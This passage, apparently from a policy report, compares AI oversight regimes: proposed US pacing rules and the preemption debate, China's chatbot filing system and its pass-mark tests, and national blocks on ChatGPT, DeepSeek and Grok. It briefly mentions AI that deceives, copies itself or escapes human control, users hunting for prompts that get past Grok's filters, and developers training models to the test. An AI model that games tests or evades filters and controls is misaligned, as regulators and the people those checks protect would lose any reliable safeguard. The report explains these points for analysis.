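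The outline leaves much of the difficulty to whoever writes the law. An agency would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to finish while the model was still changing, using tests that often cannot prove that a danger is absent. It would also need to estimate how likely the model was to escape or be stolen during training, because a model that stays on the company's servers does less harm than one on sale.

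The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one before people have understood the last. Researchers could continue with older models in the meantime, so progress would not halt.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work. A legally required wait would need a definition of "significantly more capable", or companies could split one large improvement into several small ones. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce from outside, since the forbidden use would take place on the company's own computers. This is one reason to put evaluators inside the companies, as bank supervisors place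 examiners in banks.

OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's answer to voluntary limits: "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

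### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had defended the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses are now building.

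Fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, which supports his argument. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent at one that earned $50 billion. A delay also does more harm to a challenger that has only one product and is running out of money.

But Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Anthropic's June version sets thresholds for compute and for revenue or research spending. A firm that adapts an existing model to answer insurance claims would meet neither. The state laws likewise define a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a small firm would not become one by fine-tuning a giant model. Sacks's argument about custom models is a good reason to keep these exemptions in any bill,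 but it does not describe Amodei's plan well.

A law that exempts small developers will miss some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto. But covering every dangerous model would burden some small developers. Testing models' capabilities would ease this conflict, because a cheap first test could release harmless models from the heavier duties, whatever their size.

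Sacks's objection is stronger for a company just below the frontier. It would face the full burden just as it began to threaten the leaders, and a rule that slows everyone down also tends to keep the leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Karpf favours regulation but does not want the industry to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly calls Trump foolish for opposing regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

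Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. His motives matter less than who would write the tests and whether the tests would also bind Anthropic. A power to block training would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The risk of capture is greater in details such as which private testers get a licence and who pays them. Funding testers publicly and preventing developers from choosing them would reduce that risk.

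### Federal law as a ceiling or a floor

Large developers also stand to gain if a federal law overrides (preempts) state laws, because they would follow one national rule instead of fifty different ones. Preemption would also remove protections that states have already enacted, so its value to the public depends on what replaces them.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws offered nothing to replace them. A 2025 Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected that AI would change too much in that time and that the public could be left with no regulator. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

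Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the agencies have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those SB 53 requires.

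OpenAI's June proposal links preemption of state laws to compulsory federal testing. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, it could override state laws before a working federal test existed. Anthropic would accept preemption only under a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the subjects that law covered. Amodei's November outline treats federal law mainly as a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

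Congress may take up these questions in 2027. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans have done little to pass legal limits on AI, but that Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse with the old Congress unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

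Any bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push legislators towards lighter rules. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing, which would not let officials block a release, would be easier to reconcile with the administration's position than Amodei's. The administration might also demand preemption in return. Legislators would then have to decide whether federal testing without the power to block a release is worth more than the state laws it would replace.

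## China: tests with pass marks and registration before launch

China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release until its officials are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. No US authority has this power. Developers also test their own models against a national standard with fixed pass marks. The standard mainly covers what a model says, especially about politics, and does not measure whether the model can break into a network or help someone build a weapon.

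### Which services must register

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the rules for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that they could sway opinion or help people organise. Officials interpret this broadly to include all ordinary chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.

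According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a company that develops, fine-tunes or independently runs a model must make a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company whose product only calls an already filed model through an API, such as a travel agency with a chatbot on its website, registers with the CAC's local office instead.

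By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 products had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Products must display the name and number of the model they use, which makes unregistered products easier to spot.

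The September and October filings included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. China adopted separate measures for human-like services in 2026, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists them among the country's main AI rules.

### How the review works

For a national filing, the company submits its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own security assessment. It also sets up accounts so that the CAC's provincial office can test the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies do this testing for the CAC. If the officials are not satisfied with the model's answers, the company retrains the model and tries again.

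The provincial and national offices both review the filing. Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial website, gives rough estimates of three to six months for filing and two to three months for local registration. The Interim Measures do not set a deadline for officials or require them to explain a delay.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Article 17 does not explicitly require companies to complete their filing before launch, and China's earlier rules for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after starting a service. Angela Huyue Zhang therefore describes it as a registration system, while Matt Sheehan describes it as closer to licensing because officials withhold their acceptance until they are satisfied. The practice that Bit Wise documents supports Sheehan's view, since officials test the model first and can keep it offline. No company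 formally fails, because it can always try again. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many others are pending or abandoned.

### The test in numbers

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It kept the pass marks of its predecessor, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The standard is formally a recommendation, but Bit Wise expected it to become binding in practice because companies use it to prepare their filings (*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft).

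The developer writes three banks of questions: risky questions the model must answer acceptably, questions it must refuse, and questions it must not refuse. The developer then draws a random sample from each bank.

The table shows the requirements and the results of a fictional chatbot, Lantern.

| | Risky questions | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of bank | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
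| Minimum sample | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Pass mark | At least 90% acceptable | At least 95% refused | At most 5% refused |
| Lantern, first version | 957 acceptable (95.7%): pass | 291 refused (97%): pass | 24 refused (8%): fail |
| Lantern, second version | 948 acceptable (94.8%): pass | 279 refused (93%): fail | 12 refused (4%): pass |

The first version of Lantern is too cautious. It refuses to discuss separatism, as it should, but also refuses to say which festivals Tibetans celebrate. The standard requires a model to pass every part of the output test, so Lantern does not comply. Its developer trains it to refuse less often, and the second version answers the question about festivals but also answers 21 of the 300 questions it should refuse, over the limit of 15. The developer now has to train the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, because making it more or less cautious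 overall only fixes one test by failing the other.

The developer must run the test on risky questions twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and the model must score 90 per cent both times. The test uses the model's raw output, so a filter that deletes bad answers cannot raise the score.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the average over 31 kinds of risk, none of which has its own pass mark. For some risks, the question bank needs only 20 questions out of 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on each. If Lantern answered all ten questions on one of these risks badly, its score would fall by only one percentage point.

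The standard also sets pass marks for training data. At least 96 per cent of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, and 98 per cent in a software check of at least a tenth of the data.

### Do fixed marks reward training to the test?

The standard's introduction describes it as a safety baseline for a fast-changing technology. With a fixed pass mark, a developer knows what to aim for, whereas a company following the EU's Code of Practice has to work out what counts as an "appropriate" evaluation. The limit on refusals also prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything.

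NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires, Bit Wise reports. NetEase advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

The main objection is that a developer can train its model to pass the test without making it much safer. The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retesting it, and it does not require different questions for the final assessment. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of unfamiliar risky questions badly, which is enough to fail. If the developer trains it until it answers only 3 per cent of the bank's questions badly, it will score about 97 per cent on them and pass, although it would still fail on new ones. Developers must update the bank at least once a month, but they write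 the new questions too.

A model just over the limit can also pass by chance. If it wrongly refuses 30 of the 500 questions in a bank, or 6 per cent, it will pass on a random sample of 300 about one time in six. The standard does not prohibit the developer from drawing another sample if the model fails.

The officials' own tests are the best protection against this, provided developers do not know the questions, which the CAC does not publish. The tests are less useful for checking training data. An anonymous Chinese technology worker cited by Bit Wise argues that a company could use forbidden material and hide it from the regulator. CSET, which published a translation of the standard in May 2026, finds it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

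### Political content and dangerous abilities

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health
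- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in sensitive services such as medicine

The questions a model must refuse and the list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords need to cover only the first two groups. The list must include twice as many words for each risk in the first group as for each kind of discrimination. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. The questions a model must answer also touch on politics, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". But the standard covers more than censorship. For example, an answer that encouraged a user to harm themselves would also be unacceptable.

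The standard leaves out most of the dangers that Western evaluators look for. A model could score 100 per cent on all three tests and still be able to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, because the tests do not give it tools and a network to attack. The output tests also do not require testers to try to talk the model out of its refusals. The 2024 document contained an instruction for providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard dropped the instruction.

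National Technical Committee 260, the standards body behind the 2024 document, separately published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version added the risk of AI being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a scheme for grading risks.

The third version, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further, warning in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The preface also describes models that are beginning to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that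 Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers warn about.

The framework is guidance and does not add a test of hacking or weapons knowledge to the 2025 standard. The CAC could add one to its own review without a new law, since it already has access to models before launch. For a hacking test, however, it would need testers who can build and defend a realistic network, which is a very different skill from recognising forbidden answers, the main skill required for a question bank.

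### Suspending and removing a service

The CAC and other departments can inspect a service after launch and require its provider to explain the model's training data and algorithms. If the provider breaks the rules, officials first apply the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, under Article 21 of the Interim Measures. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections by a deadline. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter.

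The regulator has used its removal powers on a large scale. In April 2026 it began a campaign against AI abuses, including models that lacked the required filing or registration. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC's Beijing office removed a number of apps, and Huawei began checking for filings in its app store.

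The published totals do not show how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, or how many went offline permanently. The campaign also covered missing labels on AI-generated content and the deliberate corruption of training data. The campaign is good evidence that China can remove products in bulk, but it is not an example of officials finding an advanced model too dangerous to remain available.

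### Published weights, foreign users and foreign suppliers

The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models. Their duties apply to services for the mainland public, so a developer that only publishes its weights has a good argument that it need not file. Anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China must file. AppInChina says that running a model independently requires the full national filing, so a Shanghai company hosting a downloaded copy would face a longer review than one using the developer's filed API.

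The Measures also exclude services offered only to users abroad, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for clearance at home. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a model's weights worldwide before any official had tested it. Officials removed nine open-source datasets in the 2026 campaign, but the Measures give them no power to recall copies that people already have.

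Foreign companies can offer registered services in China. Apple Intelligence had completed its filing for tablets and laptops by 9 November, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Chinese companies may also have more freedom to build on foreign models, because the 2024 document required any outside model a service was built on to have its own filing and the 2025 standard does not.

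If a service supplied from outside the mainland breaks Chinese rules, there may be no local company that officials can order to suspend it. Under Article 20, the CAC instead notifies other bodies to take "technical measures", which can include blocking the service's website.

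## National blocks on foreign chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Other countries have blocked foreign chatbots, mostly under laws written before the chatbots existed. Italy used data-protection law against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. South Korea and the German state of Berlin also acted against DeepSeek. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children.

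### Italy and ChatGPT

The Italian case began with press reports of a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone because it was urgent, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

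The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect banned the service.

OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante therefore did not need help from app stores or internet providers to block ChatGPT.

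On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) announced a 30 April deadline for most of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to give people in the EU a new form for refusing the use of their data in training. These changes affected the service around the model more than the model itself.

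### The fine and the court

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. The alleged breaches, listed in the later court judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), were that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had given people too little information, and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI was also accused of failing to run the information campaign that the Garante demanded in April 2023. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in Italian newspapers and online.

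The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified OpenAI of the charges.

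The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date. The judge disagreed, holding that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made its final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. She also reasoned that jurisdiction should not depend on first deciding what kind of breach a company had committed.

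This rule is clear, but it lets a company change its regulator mid-case by opening an office elsewhere. It also left the main questions undecided. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR (analysis summarised in PPC Land, 2026).

The judgment did not overturn the 2023 block, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. The court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR allows any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could still impose a short emergency block on a company based in Ireland, but the Irish authority would normally decide on a fine.

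### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

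When the Garante checked on 30 January, the DeepSeek app was no longer available, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy and ordered it to immediately stop processing their data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) also cites an English-only privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the lack of an EU representative.

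DeepSeek had offered its app in the Italian app stores until that week, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that it had never entered the market. The argument did have some basis. Under the GDPR's recitals, a website being accessible to Europeans does not by itself prove that a company is offering them a service. DeepSeek also had no Italian version and, as it later told another authority, did not advertise in Italy.

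The order had little visible effect. DeepSeek had removed the app before receiving the order, and people could still use the website or the app if they had already installed it (Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*).

Meanwhile, a second Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator AGCM, was negotiating with DeepSeek. Its decision, AGCM (2025), concerns the company's failure to warn users properly about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots produce. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, AGCM officials typed a greeting in Italian into DeepSeek and received a reply in the same language.

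Six days later the AGCM closed its case in return for binding commitments. DeepSeek promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, provide terms of use in Italian, and work to make its models hallucinate less. The AGCM described the Italian version as DeepSeek's first adaptation of its site for any country. DeepSeek could be fined up to €10 million if it does not make the changes, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

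The two authorities enforced different laws, so their decisions did not formally conflict. In practice, however, one had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, while the other agreed on how DeepSeek should inform its Italian users.

### South Korea's pause on downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) took a milder approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend downloads. DeepSeek accepted and admitted that it had overlooked some of the country's privacy rules. The app was removed from local app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025. Installed copies still worked, and the PIPC advised people not to enter personal information into them (Fortune (2025)). The website also remained available, according to The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025).

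The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the commission concluded DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies abroad without proper consent. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had also received what users typed. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April (The Express Tribune, 2025).

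DeepSeek had claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but it had no way to identify them until it introduced age checks during the inspection. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent to Volcano Engine and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of a corrective order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

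The app returned to the stores on 28 April, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean but accepted only some of the recommendations. The PIPC obtained useful changes without cutting off existing users, but those users remained exposed to the practices it was investigating.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

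Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to make its transfers of German users' data to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did not comply. Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

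On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). She said DeepSeek had not shown that data in China had protection equivalent to that in the EU (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). DeepSeek would have found it harder to deny serving Germany than Italy, because its app was described in German in the app stores and worked in German.

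Anyone can send a notice under Article 16, and the platform then decides what to do. Apple and Google refused to block the app, according to the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The commissioner planned to challenge their refusal through the platforms' own complaint systems and, if that failed, possibly through an out-of-court settlement body. Such a body's decision does not bind either side, so winning there would not force Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

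The notice came from an authority responsible for deciding disputed questions about Chinese surveillance law, rather than from an ordinary user or a competitor. But under Article 16 Kamp could only ask the stores to accept her decision, and a store might reasonably hesitate to remove an app over such a question, particularly before a court has ruled.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 the complaint was that people were using simple text prompts to make Grok sexualise photographs of women and children, often on Musk's social network, X.

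The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective technical safeguards and moderation, according to TechNode Global (2026). On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying users. The MCMC called the companies' responses "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026).

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Berry (2026) reports in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* that they were the first countries to do so. The Philippines followed, according to LexisNexis' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

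Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private operators of electronic systems to restrict access to Grok, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Malaysia relied on its 1998 communications law. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) identifies the provision as Section 233, which covers obscene and offensive content online.

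Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met with X. The MCMC said X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)).

Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after X promised in writing to comply with Indonesian law, according to Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026). In its letter, X described stronger technical protection, limits on certain features, stricter internal rules and procedures for responding to incidents. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that the ministry would keep testing these measures and could block Grok again if they failed. Continued testing is a better safeguard than relying on a company's promise, because people quickly look for new prompts that get past a filter.

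### Slower procedures in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Both were still investigating when Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February.

Ofcom must give a company its provisional findings and a chance to reply before fining it, and needs a court order to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service. The Commission must also hear the company before fining it, but can order interim measures in urgent cases. Britain's maximum fine is 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and the EU's is 6 per cent. Fines of that size matter even to a company that might tolerate losing a small market for three weeks.

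Italy's Garante had blocked ChatGPT within ten days in 2023, but it responded to AI-generated fake images by warning users of the tools that make them. It gave Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples (Garante Privacy, 2026). X's European company is in Ireland, which may help explain why the Garante did not take the lead against Grok.

The slower procedures produce reasons that a company can challenge, and an EU decision can cover 27 countries at once. But new images can harm people in those countries while the investigation continues. An early temporary restriction on Grok's image tool, with a prompt hearing, would have protected them better and left the rest of the chatbot available.

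### The cases compared

The number of days runs from the order or removal to the date when access began to return.

| Case | Legal basis | Who cut off access | Developer's response | Days until return | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR, urgent order | OpenAI | Cooperated and changed its privacy information and opt-outs | 29 | ChatGPT through a VPN, and other firms' products built on OpenAI's models |
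| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR, urgent order | DeepSeek removed its app, but its website stayed open | Denied that EU law applied | App still absent in December 2025 | The website, installed apps and downloaded weights |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek suspended downloads | Admitted failings and accepted some recommendations | 72 | The website, installed apps and downloaded weights |
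| DeepSeek, Germany | GDPR, through DSA notices | Nobody, because Apple and Google refused | Did not comply | No block | Everything |
| Grok, Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | The communications ministry | Promised safeguards in writing | 22 | Grok through a VPN |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | The MCMC | Confirmed that safeguards were in place | 12 | Grok through a VPN |

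A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so someone in Jakarta can appear to be in Singapore. This gets round a company's block on visitors with Italian internet addresses. It usually also gets round a block by local internet providers, which refuse to look up a site's address or carry traffic to it.

Removing an app from app stores is easier to enforce because two companies control most of the market, but it mainly stops new installations. It gives a developer that wants new users a reason to negotiate, but does much less to protect people who already have the app.

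### Why older laws came first

This is partly because Italy blocked ChatGPT before the EU had adopted its AI Act, and the Commission could not request a model's withdrawal under that law until August 2026, seven months after the Grok blocks.

The older laws also require evidence that is much easier to gather. The Garante needed two days to question DeepSeek, read its privacy policy, try its website and issue an order, while the UK AI Security Institute needed five months to prepare Zero Energy for its hacking tests. In Malaysia the images were evidence of a breach, so officials did not have to predict what a future user might do.

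These laws also have a clear link to the country. Data-protection law covers people there, wherever the company is based, and a telecoms regulator supervises the networks they use to reach a foreign service.

But a law that wasn't designed for chatbots may fit them poorly. Italy's communications regulator argued that it, rather than the AGCM, was responsible for DeepSeek's warnings, because the chatbot worked like a search engine and so fell under the DSA. The AGCM disagreed because DeepSeek can chat, write poems and solve mathematical problems without searching the web.

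None of the orders depended on testing for dangerous abilities such as hacking, which is a more serious limitation and one that China's output tests share. A harmless model could be blocked from a market because of where its developer stores conversations.

### What a block cannot reach

Whether a gap in a block matters depends on the harm the authority is trying to prevent. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a hospital in Milan could run one on its own servers and process patients' information without the data transfers to China that concerned the Garante. If the Garante had instead objected to what the model could do, the hospital's copy would have raised the same concern as DeepSeek's own service.

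Any access to Grok that a national block leaves open can still cause harm, because the harm comes from the images Grok makes. The person pictured may also live in a different country from the user. An Indonesian block can stop people in Indonesia from using Grok, but it can't stop someone in Canada from sexualising a photograph of an Indonesian woman and posting it online. To protect her, X would have to change Grok everywhere.

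A block also does not undo earlier harm. OpenAI had already trained its models when Italy intervened, and DeepSeek had already sent Korean users' messages to Volcano Engine. South Korea asked for those messages to be deleted, but a foreign regulator would find it hard to check whether any copies remained.

### Changes to the product

South Korea provides the clearest evidence that an intervention changed a product. During the suspension and inspection, DeepSeek added age checks, stopped sending users' messages to Volcano Engine and wrote a Korean privacy policy. In Italy, OpenAI gave users more control over their data. Both interventions affected more than whether the chatbot was available, but neither company had to change what its model could do.

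The effect of the blocks on Grok is harder to judge. X promised safeguards after the blocks, but pressure from several countries had already led it to limit image generation the day before Indonesia acted. The blocks probably gave X a stronger reason to negotiate with Indonesia and Malaysia, but they did not cause every change it made that month.

South Korea's recommendation led DeepSeek to adopt new privacy practices, while Italy's more strictly worded "definitive" order left its website running. The companies' willingness to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the form of the order. DeepSeek appointed representatives to deal with the Korean authorities but told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market. Even so, it later made commitments to the AGCM, which could fine it but had not told it to leave.

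Those commitments include the only promise in the DeepSeek cases to improve the model's answers. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told The Star that the new warnings and terms would be fairly easy to introduce but that the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee". DeepSeek must report on its progress within 120 days. To check whether the models hallucinate less, the AGCM would need to ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers.

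## Enforcing an order against a developer abroad

Authorities can make a foreign chatbot harder to reach, as the blocks on DeepSeek and Grok showed. They have much less control over a model that people can download. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched on its own services on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November. They appeared on the download site Hugging Face on schedule, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

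Suppose that in early 2027 the European Commission concludes that the model gives criminals too much help with hacking, and requests its withdrawal and recall. The Commission has announced no such step, but Moonshot itself saw a risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

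### Moonshot's presence in Europe

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company, but its *Terms of Service* (2026) name a Singapore company as the contracting party for users abroad. Its *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists the filings it has made in China. Moonshot has no publicly known EU subsidiary, authorised representative or notification to the Commission, and it has not signed the Code of Practice. It may still have a representative, because the AI Act does not require providers to publish their representative's name. Some Chinese developers use representation services. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act* shows MiniMax and Kling AI among the firm's customers, but does not specify which law it represents them under.

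Moonshot's models have reached European customers. The German reseller Gosign offered the previous model, Kimi K3, through operators in the EU. Gosign's *Kimi* records that access ended on 11 September 2026, but gives no reason.

### Whether the AI Act covers the model

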